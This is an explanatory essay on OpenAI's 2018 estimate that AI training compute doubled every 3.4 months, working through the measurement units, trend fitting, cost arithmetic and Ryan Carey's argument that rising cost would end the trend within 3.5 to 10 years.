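# OpenAI's 2018 estimate that AI training compute doubles every 3.4 months, and what became of it

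## How training compute is measured and what a doubling time means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train one AI model. It has grown very fast since about 2010. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so people who forecast AI progress care about how fast it grows and how long the growth can last. In May 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Within weeks the researcher Ryan Carey argued that rising cost would have to end the trend within 3.5 to 10 years. Growth did slow, most likely around 2018, though it is less clear whether cost was the reason. Following the dispute requires a few units and some arithmetic with logarithms.

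### Counting the operations in a training run

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs an example through the function to get an output (the forward pass). It then measures how wrong the output was, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this over a huge number of examples. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition, and each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

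In a simple network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per forward pass, or two FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, which brings the total to about six FLOP per parameter per example. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a large database of AI models, therefore gives the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × examples × passes through the data. For a language model, an example is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model with one billion parameters trained on one pass through 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

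FLOP is an amount, while FLOP/s (operations per second) is a speed. A machine running at one petaflop/s performs 10^15 operations per second. In a day, or 86,400 seconds, it performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, an amount called a petaflop/s-day. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI used this unit in *AI and compute* (2018), rounding it to 10^20 operations and comparing it to the kilowatt-hour, which also multiplies a rate by a time. The small language model above needs about 1.4 petaflop/s-days. In 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly 6 million petaflop/s-days.

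When a developer does not publish enough detail to count operations, training compute can instead be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and by their speed. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work on a single V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. No chip runs at its peak for a whole training run, because it spends time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The fraction of the peak it achieves is its utilization, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50% for typical large runs. Assuming 30% utilization, the estimate for iGPT-L is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 94 petaflop/s-days.

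Many of the numbers are therefore estimates, some of them rough. Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by precision, with 90% ranges of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 has the least precise grade because its estimate relies on secondhand reports. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, an error of a factor of 3 equals about five months of growth, and an error of a factor of 31 about seventeen months. Errors of that size have little effect on a trend over which compute grew a hundred-thousandfold, but they make it hard to tell in which year the growth rate changed.

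### One run is not the whole company

Training compute here means only the compute used in the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. It excludes the compute developers use to run many smaller experiments, train models they never release, generate artificial training data, and run finished models for users, which is called inference.

The final training run is a fairly small part of research and development compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai over roughly the following year. OpenAI spent about $500 million out of $5 billion on the final runs of several models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference that year, which would make final runs about 7% of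 all its compute spending.

The compute used in a company's largest training run can change without a matching change in its total computing capacity. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI notes that the build-out of computing infrastructure continued. A company could also, in principle, enlarge its biggest run without buying more chips, by taking them away from all its other work. If that run uses 7% of the company's compute, this allows roughly a fourteenfold increase, enough for about thirteen months of growth at one doubling every 3.4 months.

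*AI and compute* follows the compute used in a single training run, on the grounds that this number is the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The capacity of the biggest data center is a poorer guide, because only so many chips can usefully work on one model at the same time.

### From doubling times to yearly factors

A quantity that doubles every T months doubles 12/T times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. Conversely, a quantity that grows by a factor of g each year has a doubling time of 12 / log₂(g) months.

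| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5x | about 205,000x |
| 5.2 months | 5x | about 3,000x |
| 6 months | 4x | about 1,000x |
| 24 months | 1.4x | about 5.7x |

Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Over five years, compute grows 205,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months and a thousandfold if it doubles every 6 months. Rounding errors also compound, so describing a 3.4-month doubling time as "about tenfold a year" understates growth over ten years by a factor of four.

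The last row of the table shows the pace of Moore's law, which is named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore and says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often apply the law loosely to computing speed or to how much computing a dollar buys, which may grow at different rates from transistor counts.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary chart a quantity that keeps doubling lies flat along the bottom for most of its history and then shoots off the top. Charts of training compute use a logarithmic vertical axis instead, on which each equal step upward multiplies the quantity by ten (one "order of magnitude"). Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line,

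log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (years),

where the slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. A slope of 0.7, for example, means a factor of 10^0.7, or 5, each year.

Real models scatter around any such line. Researchers usually fit the line by least squares, choosing a and b to minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) fit their trends this way in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. To estimate the uncertainty in a slope, they repeat the fit on 1,000 random resamplings of their data, each time also multiplying every estimate by a random number between one half and two, and report the range of slopes.

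In a least-squares fit, a point's influence on the slope is proportional to how far its date is from the average date of the series. Points at either end therefore have the most influence, and their influence is greater when the series is short.

An invented example shows how much two outliers can change a fitted doubling time. Suppose there are six models, one a year, whose compute grows by 4x a year, so that the doubling time is 6 months. If the last two models instead use a hundred times as much compute as this trend predicts, the fitted slope rises from 0.60 to 1.06 orders of magnitude a year, and the doubling time falls to 3.4 months. (The match with OpenAI's figure is a coincidence. OpenAI's data had fifteen systems, and this example does not reconstruct them.) If the series then runs for six more years, with every later model back on the original trend, the two high points barely affect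 the fit, which gives 6.3 months. But a fit to the same series that starts at the two high points gives 11.4 months, even though the underlying trend is the same in every case.

The real data contain two points roughly like this, DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. In a 2024 study of compute trends, Epoch AI found that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, and left them out of its preferred fit. I don't think that choice is purely statistical, and it has a drawback.

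Somebody paid to train both systems, so there is reason to include them in a study of what developers can afford, even if they might be left out of a study of how large models usually develop.

### From compute to cost

Price-performance is the amount of computation that one dollar buys, in FLOP per dollar. The cost of a training run follows directly:

cost = compute / price-performance.

Denain and Wu use a more detailed version. They multiply a chip's peak speed by its utilization and by 3,600 seconds to get the FLOP it delivers in an hour. They then divide the run's compute by that number to get chip-hours, and multiply by the rental price per chip-hour. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, needs about 9.4 million chip-hours at 30% utilization and costs about $19 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu allow utilization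 to range from 15 to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3.00, which puts the cost of the same run between $12 million and $56 million. Dollar figures for single runs are therefore somewhat uncertain. Growth rates are more reliable, because an assumption that is wrong by the same factor every year does not change them.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so on a logarithmic scale cost grows at the rate of compute minus the rate of price-performance. In terms of doubling times,

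1/T(cost) = 1/T(compute) − 1/T(price-performance).

Suppose compute doubles every 3.4 months and price-performance every 48 months. Cost then grows by 1/3.4 − 1/48 = 0.294 − 0.021 = 0.273 doublings a month, which means it doubles about every 3.7 months and grows 9.7x a year. Even if price-performance doubled every 24 months, cost would still double about every 4 months. When compute grows this much faster than chips improve, almost all of the growth has to come from higher spending.

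Current figures fit the identity reasonably well. In the November 2026 update of *Trends in AI*, Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows 5x a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that training costs grow 3.4x a year, close to Epoch AI's own figure of 3.5x. An exact match would be surprising, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023.

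### Record, frontier and notable models

A growth rate also depends on which models go into the fit, and researchers have used three different populations.

Record models are those that used more training compute than any model known before them. They come closest to the ordinary meaning of "the largest training run", but there are few of them and the jumps between them are uneven. Sevilla and colleagues had only 26 from 1952 to 2022, excluding the two AlphaGo systems, and they caution against fitting trends to records because outliers are likely to dominate. A record series also cannot go down. If one project sets a very high mark, the series may gain no points in the following years, even if everyone else's training compute is growing quickly.

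Epoch AI defines frontier models as those among the ten largest at the time of their release. One unusually large model then takes only one of the ten places, so later models can still qualify. The exact cutoff seems not to matter much, since Epoch AI finds growth of between 5.2x and 5.4x a year from 2010 to May 2024 for any cutoff from the top five to the top twenty.

Epoch AI classes a model as notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, a record on a recognized benchmark, historical importance or significant use. Models of any size can qualify, so a small but influential university model counts as much in the database as a giant commercial one.

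Training compute has grown at different rates in these populations. Epoch AI found that from 2010 to May 2024 it grew 5.3x a year for frontier models (a doubling time of 5.0 months) and 4.1x a year for notable models (5.9 months). For notable language models, it grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 onward, doubling every 3.7 months. Language models started with far less compute than the largest systems of their day, so they could outgrow the frontier only until they caught up and the largest of them became the frontier. Epoch AI dates this to around 2020 and finds that compute for the largest language models has since grown about 5x a year.

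## OpenAI's 2018 case for continued growth

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute* on OpenAI's website on May 16, 2018. They estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems, plotted the estimates on a logarithmic scale and fitted a line, which had a doubling time of 3.4 months. In their main comparison, AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet. AlexNet was a neural network that in 2012 recognized objects in photographs far better than any earlier program. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned Go by playing against itself.

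### Which systems went into the trend

Amodei and Hernandez chose systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. They set no numerical thresholds, so another researcher applying the same criteria could have chosen different systems. Besides AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the list included 13 systems: six that dealt mainly with images, two translation systems, a speech recognizer, three game players, and an early attempt to design neural networks automatically.

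DQN, which learned to play Atari games in 2013, fits the rule badly because it used little compute for its time. *AI and compute* charts it at 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 of what AlexNet had used the year before. If Amodei and Hernandez included DQN in their fit, this low early point made the line somewhat steeper.

The chart also left out secret work, because it included only systems with enough published detail. Amodei and Hernandez thought companies might already be training systems on AlphaGo Zero's scale for their own products. If so, the largest training run by 2018 could have used more compute than any on the chart.

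The trend also does not describe influential research in general. The copy of the post now on OpenAI's site, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, has an appendix of notable results that needed little compute and were not part of the analysis. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, four months later, used nearly 20,000 times as much.

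### Two estimates for AlexNet

For most systems, Amodei and Hernandez counted operations. AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs to process one image. Each pair is two FLOP, and adding the backward pass triples the work. The training set had 1.2 million images, and AlexNet went through it 90 times, so the total is

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

Amodei and Hernandez, presumably starting from less rounded inputs, got 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

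For a significant minority of the systems they used chip time instead. AlexNet's creators had reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) made for video games. Each has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. With an assumed utilization of 33%, the total is

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP,

or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, about 7% more than the count.

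*AI and compute* gives both estimates for four other systems as well (all figures in petaflop/s-days):

| System | Task | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | designing networks | 22 | 31 |

The largest gap is about 40%, which is small on a chart that covers eight orders of magnitude. But the agreement depends partly on judgment. OpenAI based its default utilization of 33% on its own experience and changed it where it had more specific information. It used 50% for Deep Speech 2, where the default would have given a chip-time estimate of about 0.16, roughly half the count.

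The training compute for Google's translation system was harder to estimate because the published details covered a research version, which took about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but made one pass through it instead of ten, so it should have needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, to get 79 petaflop/s-days. The full range is 25 to 250 petaflop/s-days, or about a factor of three either side of their figure. That is at the edge of the accuracy they claimed for their estimates overall, which was within a factor of 2 to 3.

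### Checking the slope

The endpoints, AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, give a rough check of the doubling time. They are 61 months apart, and a 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which works out to one doubling about every 3.4 months.

If the estimates for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero are each off by a factor of 3 in opposite directions, the ratio between them is off by a factor of 9, or 3.2 doublings, and the doubling time could be anywhere from 2.9 to 4.1 months. With a doubling time of 6 months, compute would have grown only about 1,150-fold over the same period, so the estimates would have to be off by a combined factor of 260. Measurement error therefore can't explain the steep growth. The choice of endpoints matters more, and AlphaGo Zero in particular has had a large effect on later fits.

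The first version of the post gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day later, quotes that figure and the chart's caption, which gives 3.43 months. OpenAI later changed the text to 3.4, which looks like a corrected rounding error rather than a new analysis. Over five years, the change raises the implied growth from about 145,000 times to about 205,000 times.

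OpenAI also changed the doubling time it gave for Moore's law from 18 months, which implies a 12-fold rise in computing power since 2012, to two years, which implies a 7-fold rise. Both are far smaller than the 300,000-fold rise it estimated for AI training compute.

### What drove the growth

*AI and compute* divides the history into four eras. Before 2012, AI researchers rarely used GPUs, which perform many simple operations at once. Without GPUs, any of the results on the chart would have been difficult to achieve.

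From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, each with a speed of 1 to 2 trillion FLOP/s, because few researchers had the software and equipment to train on many at once. Training runs used between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days of compute.

From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, each with a speed of 5 to 10 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. They usually split the work through data parallelism, in which each chip processes different examples and the chips pool their results to adjust the parameters. Adding chips this way makes each adjustment more accurate, but beyond some point the extra accuracy helps little. Amodei and Hernandez thought this kept larger runs from being worthwhile.

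In 2016 and 2017, researchers found several ways past that limit. Some learned to train well with very large batches of examples. Others used architecture search, which trains thousands of candidate networks and looks for the best design. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which the program searches through many possible moves, a network learns to imitate the resulting choices, and the better network then improves the next search. Many chips can play the practice games at once. Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, and faster connections between chips also helped.

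From the second era to the third, the typical number of chips rose about tenfold and the speed of each chip fivefold. Amodei and Hernandez attributed the overall trend partly to better hardware, but mostly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were "willing to pay the economic cost of doing so."

They did not quantify the two parts in 2018. In a 2023 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?*, Hernandez attributed a factor of around 40,000 to higher spending and perhaps 8 to Moore's law. These multiply to 320,000, so he may have divided the total by an assumed gain from hardware instead of adding up actual spending. On this split, spending grew about eightfold a year and accounts for about 15 of the 18 doublings in the trend OpenAI reported.

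### Reasons to expect more growth

Amodei and Hernandez expected hardware to improve. Many startups were developing chips specifically for AI, and some promised large gains in operations per watt within one or two years. Chips that do more operations per watt also tend to do more per dollar. Amodei and Hernandez also thought that rearranging existing hardware might make the same operations cheaper.

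Hernandez later described the limits of this argument to Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. For decades specialized chips had seldom been worth making, because general-purpose processors overtook them within two to four years. He thought AI chips might do better because so many companies were trying to build them, but he saw them mostly as a one-time gain on top of Moore's law, not a faster rate of growth. Even a tenfold gain would equal only 3.3 doublings, or about eleven months of growth at the 3.4-month rate.

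The post's second argument was that researchers could combine the new methods of running chips in parallel, multiplying the number of chips they could use. The architecture search on OpenAI's chart trained 12,800 small networks on 800 GPUs over 28 days. If researchers replaced each of those GPUs with a group of 100 chips working together on one network, the same search would use 80,000 chips, though the result might not justify the expense.

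Companies could also spend more on training. *AI and compute* put the purchase price of the hardware behind the largest training runs in the single-digit millions of dollars. The amortized cost, which counts only the share of the hardware's working life that a run uses, was much lower. (A one-month run on a $5 million cluster that lasts three years uses a thirty-sixth of its life, or about $140,000.) Most neural network computation went into inference rather than training, so companies already owned far more chips than the largest runs used. They could repurpose some of those chips for training or afford to buy more.

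Hernandez gave Koehler and colleagues an example of how much computing inference can require. In about 2013 or 2014, he said, Google calculated that it would have to double its data centers if about a fifth of searches came in by voice. A company that would have to spend that much to run a model has good reason to spend heavily on training a better one. Hernandez also said that chips doing other work in cloud data centers and gaming computers could quickly move to AI. He thought capital moves faster than people, who need years to get a PhD.

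Finally, Amodei and Hernandez noted that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware, so that "absolute limits remain far away." That limit was far away in dollars, but if the trend continued, the hardware for a single run would take up the entire world budget in five to six years. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, and the 3.4-month trend implies that cost doubles every 3.7 to 4 months. Amodei and Hernandez did not do this calculation, but they did write that cost would eventually limit the use of more chips and that physics would limit the efficiency of each one. Eight weeks later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how soon cost would become a limit.

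### "Several more years" and five years

*AI and compute* makes a cautious forecast. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that "we could see" the trend continue for several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. They concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term," a claim that someone who thought the trend had an even chance of ending within a year could have accepted.

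*AI and Compute* argued that even a reasonable possibility of rapid progress made it urgent to start work on safety and on malicious uses of AI. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that one could just as easily read the data as evidence against rapid progress. Hernandez partly agreed in his 2020 interview. He said that if rising compute had been driving much of the progress, then progress should slow when the rise ended, and that he had only modestly raised his own expectations of how fast AI would progress.

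Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, went further in testimony on June 26, 2018, before two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. According to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he described the 3.5-month doubling and said that "we expect this to continue for the next five years." He added that this would require only proven hardware technologies, not breakthroughs in quantum or optical computing.

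Brockman's illustration suggests that "this" meant the full rate, though the word alone could refer to rapid growth in general. He compared the rise since 2012 to a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasts 800 years, which is a factor of about 290,000. After five more years, he said, the battery would last 100 million years. That is a further factor of 125,000, which takes about 17 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. Later in the hearing he spoke of about ten orders of magnitude over the decade, which also fits that rate.

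The battery comparison, applied to AlexNet's 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, implies a forecast of about 200 million petaflop/s-days, or 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP, for the largest training run of mid-2023. That is more than thirty times the compute of the largest run known in 2026.

Brockman's prepared statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is weaker. He wrote that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, without saying for how long. The five-year horizon applies to a different claim, in the next paragraph, that current technology "allows for substantial increases in compute each year" for at least that long. Growth of 3x or 4x a year would satisfy this. His evidence was also mostly about hardware. OpenAI was tracking more than 45 startups building AI computers, and he expected gains as these machines reached the market and researchers learned to use many of them together. He did not discuss who would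 pay for 17 more doublings.

Both versions also slightly overstate how long the growth had lasted. Brockman wrote that compute had doubled every 3.5 months "for the past six years," increasing 300,000-fold in total. But OpenAI's series ended in December 2017, and the 300,000-fold rise took about five years. Six years at that rate would have increased compute 1.6 million-fold.

Brockman argued that while compute was growing so quickly, nobody could rule out artificial general intelligence coming sooner than people expected, though he didn't predict that it would. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman also asked Congress to pay for better measurement of AI progress.

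### The 2019 addendum

In 2019 OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 in an addendum by Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and the original authors. It covers 11 older learning systems, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network. From 1959 to 2012 training compute doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law. It rose roughly 100-million-fold over those 53 years, then another 300,000-fold in the next five.

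The older estimates are rougher, intended to be right only within a factor of ten, because researchers often left out details of their computers. Over such a long period, an error of that size at one end would change the two-year doubling time by only about three months.

Histories of AI usually describe cycles of enthusiasm and "AI winters," when funding dried up. The addendum found little sign of these cycles in the compute used by learning systems. But it did not count expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, which attracted much of the investment at the time. Total spending on AI may therefore still have swung widely.

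Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues that there was a "clear kink" in the graph at 2012, which he attributed to AlexNet. Earlier learning systems had never performed well enough to make anyone want to keep investing more. AlexNet ran on more or less a souped-up gaming computer, so there was a lot of room to scale up, and researchers found that larger systems worked better. The addendum similarly but more tentatively suggests that growth depended on how much compute was available and how much people were willing to spend.

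The longer series weakens one of the reasons Amodei and Hernandez gave in 2018, the precedent of other exponential trends in computing. That precedent is strong for steadily cheaper chips, which had kept training compute doubling every two years for half a century. But the growth after 2012 was seven times as fast and came mostly from larger budgets, for which there were only about five years of data. The addendum described the future as very uncertain, but said it was still difficult to be confident that the rapid growth would stop.

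## The case that cost would end the trend within years

In July 2018 Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, calculated that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years before it became too expensive, depending on who paid for the training and how quickly computation got cheaper. In January 2022 two analysts at a Washington policy institute ran much the same calculation with newer data and found that by June 2026 a training run on the trend line would cost more than the annual GDP of the United States.

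Both arguments are that, if the trend continued, a single training run would eventually cost more than anyone could spend, so the trend must end by then.

### Carey's premises

Carey needed four numbers: how fast training compute was growing, how fast compute was getting cheaper, how much the largest training run cost at the time, and the most anyone could spend on one.

He used the 3.5-month doubling time for compute from the first version of OpenAI's post. A tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings, or 0.97 years at that rate.

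Carey took his price trends from AI Impacts' late-2017 assessment, *Recent trend in the cost of computing*. Over the previous quarter century, the computation a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years, but recent progress looked slower. AI Impacts concentrated on GPUs, which did far more operations per dollar than ordinary processors, supercomputers or rented cloud machines. Peak speeds and launch prices from Wikipedia suggested a tenfold improvement every 10 to 16 years. Old price lists from Passmark, a benchmarking company, suggested a doubling every 3.7 years, or a tenfold improvement every 12. Carey used a range of 4 to 12 years for a tenfold improvement.

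The data were messy, and AI Impacts warned that it had looked for errors when a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining errors probably leaned toward what it expected to find. Still, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) uses a trend fitted to 470 GPUs in which price-performance rises tenfold in 8.2 years, near the middle of Carey's range.

Carey set two spending ceilings. The largest private research budgets in 2017 were Amazon's, at $22.6 billion, and Google's, at $16.6 billion, so he assumed a company could spend at most $20 billion on one training run. He assumed the US government could spend at most 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, citing the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as precedents.

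These ceilings are generous, which suits an argument about the latest date at which the trend could end. A company would reach the first only by spending a whole year's research budget on one model. The government precedents also fell short of 1% of GDP a year. Carey's source for the Manhattan Project compares its entire three-year cost with the GDP of 1945 alone, and NASA's spending peaked at about 0.55% of GDP in 1966.

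### What AlphaGo Zero cost

The present cost was harder to establish. Carey used two pieces of evidence to estimate that AlphaGo Zero, the largest run on OpenAI's chart, cost about $10 million, including the experiments that led up to the final run.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said that the hardware used to train the system cost as much as $35 million. DeepMind also used that hardware for other projects. After allowing for this and for other costs such as electricity, Carey estimated that training the system cost $10 million to $30 million.

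He also estimated the computation's cost at the public rental price for Google's TPUs, $6.50 an hour, and again got $35 million. He did not show the calculation, but *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post from that March, reaches the same figure. DeepMind had reported that a smaller version of the system played 4.9 million games against itself in 72 hours, taking 0.4 seconds per move on a machine with four TPUs. At that speed, one machine could make 648,000 moves in 72 hours. At an average of 211 moves per game, the games contained about a billion moves, so DeepMind must have used about 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs. Renting that many for 72 hours would cost about $3 million for the smaller version.

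The full version played 29 million games over 40 days, using a network with twice as many layers. If each move therefore took 0.8 seconds, the cost is

29 million × 211 × 0.8 seconds × 4 TPUs × $6.50 per hour ≈ $35 million.

Carey thought public cloud prices were probably ten times Google's internal computing costs. On that assumption, the final run cost about $3 million and the whole project between $3 million and $10 million. His $10 million figure is where his two ranges meet.

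The two figures of $35 million look like independent confirmation, but one is the price of buying the hardware and the other the price of renting it for 40 days. Epoch AI thought the match was probably a coincidence. The rental figure may also be too high for another reason. According to Google's launch announcement, which a reader quoted under the AI Impacts page, $6.50 paid for an hour on a device with four chips. The blog post charges that price for each of the four TPUs in a machine. (The rented chips were also a newer generation than the ones that played AlphaGo Zero's games, so even a corrected count would be rough.)

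Epoch AI's standard method gives an estimate of $1.5 million. It divides the run's compute by the average price-performance of GPUs at the time, assuming that chips run at 35% of their peak speed and last two years. Epoch AI considered the result too low for this system, and took Hassabis's remark as evidence for a cost of at least about $17 million. Published estimates for the most expensive run of its day range from $1.5 million to $35 million, a factor of 23.

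### The formula

Carey's calculation is an instance of a general formula:

years left = log₁₀(ceiling / present cost) / (g − p)

Here g is the growth rate of compute and p is the growth rate of price-performance, both in orders of magnitude per year. The numerator is the number of tenfold cost increases left before the ceiling. The denominator is how many of those increases the trend produces each year.

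A company's spending ceiling of $20 billion is 2,000 times the present cost of $10 million, a gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude. The government's ceiling is 20,000 times the present cost, a gap of 4.3. Compute grows by 1/0.97 = 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, while price-performance improves by between 1/12 = 0.08 and 1/4 = 0.25. Cost therefore rises by 0.78 to 0.95 orders of magnitude a year, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years.

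Carey's post gives 1.13 to 1.39 years for cost to grow tenfold, because of a mistake in a footnote. He subtracted the growth rate of price-performance from 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow by an order of magnitude, instead of from 1.03, the number of orders of magnitude it grew per year. The mistake barely changes the result because the two numbers are so close. If compute had been doubling every six months, the same mistake would have made cost grow tenfold every 0.63 years, and he would surely have noticed that cost was growing much faster than compute itself.

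| Who pays | Tenfold increases left | Carey's result | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company, up to $20 billion | 3.3 | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| US government, up to $200 billion | 4.3 | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| US government, if new hardware also makes compute 1,000 times cheaper | 7.3 | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

In his text, Carey rounds the first two results to 3.5–4.5 and 5–6 years. The "10" in his headline range comes from the third case, which assumes that specialized chips bring a thousandfold gain on top of the ordinary improvement in price-performance. That gain adds three tenfold increases, or three to four years. Correcting the footnote shortens the first two cases by half a year or less and the third by at most ten months, which slightly strengthens his conclusion.

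It is also somewhat unclear which date to count from. Carey counted from July 2018, but the $10 million run dates from October 2017. If the trend had continued in between, the largest run would already have been roughly four to five times as expensive, and the trend would reach each limit about nine months sooner.

### Why the ceiling hardly matters

Even large changes in Carey's assumptions move his dates very little, because the formula takes the logarithm of the spending ceiling and the trend was so fast. Doubling the ceiling adds four or five months. A government willing to spend $2 trillion instead of $200 billion could keep up with the trend for only 13 to 15 months longer.

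The assumed cost of AlphaGo Zero also makes little difference. Starting from $1.5 million instead of $10 million makes each date about a year later, and starting from $35 million makes it seven or eight months earlier. Chip prices matter even less. If computation stopped getting cheaper, the government would reach its limit only about four months earlier than under Carey's slower rate of price decline.

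The argument therefore depends little on its less certain premises. Even if Carey's estimate of the largest affordable run were wrong by a factor of ten, the conclusion would be nearly the same. The growth rate matters more because the formula divides by it. In 2023, Epoch AI applied the same formula to a $3.27 million run from mid-2022, with a ceiling of 1% of US GDP. If cost rose by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, Epoch's estimated rate for all notable models, a run would reach the ceiling in 2032. At 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, its estimated rate for the largest models, a run would reach it in 2047.

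So the formula tightly limits how long a very fast trend can last, but only loosely limits how long compute can keep growing at a slower pace.

### An upper bound

Carey stressed that his figures were upper bounds. He said the trend might end sooner, suddenly or gradually, for instance if AI research turned out to be less economically useful than people hoped. He gave no probability for an early end and no best guess for the date, so a slowdown in 2019 would have fit his argument as well as one in 2023.

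Carey allowed that the trend could continue past this limit if the economy itself grew tenfold or more every year, because the ceiling would then rise as fast as the cost. He called this a really extreme scenario and thought that only enormous gains from very powerful AI could bring it about.

The upper bound was still low enough to conflict with what OpenAI was telling Congress. In a footnote, Carey called Greg Brockman's forecast of five more years "a bold prediction according to my models." Under those models, companies would have dropped out by then, and the government could keep up for at most one more year. With the corrected arithmetic, five years is in the middle of the range for how long the government could keep up, so the trend could have lasted that long only with a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a large drop in the cost of computation.

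### How far the trend could get first

In the second half of his post, Carey compared the compute the trend would reach with several estimates of what human-level AI might require. Starting from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days, the trend would reach about 13 million petaflop/s-days after 3.7 years and about 5.6 × 10^13 after ten.

His first milestone was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood. The idea is that a system with that much compute, and a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, should be able to learn what an 18-year-old has learned. AI Impacts collected estimates of the compute needed to simulate a brain, and their median was 10^18 FLOP per second of brain activity. Eighteen years at that rate takes about 7 million petaflop/s-days, and the trend would reach that amount before companies ran out of money.

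The estimates behind that median ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. At the low end, running a brain through childhood would take about 200 petaflop/s-days, and AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times that. At the high end, which assumes a simulation of all the chemical activity in the brain's cells, the trend would not reach the compute needed for a childhood even after ten years.

Carey also derived the median figure from a model of 10^11 neurons at 1.2 million FLOP/s each. Those numbers multiply to 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is lower than his figure, so on that model the milestone would come about eleven months earlier than he calculated.

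A second milestone accounted for AI systems learning more slowly than people. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. At an hour per game, a person would need about 285 years to play that many. The trend would take 14 more months to reach the compute needed to simulate a brain for 285 years instead of 18.

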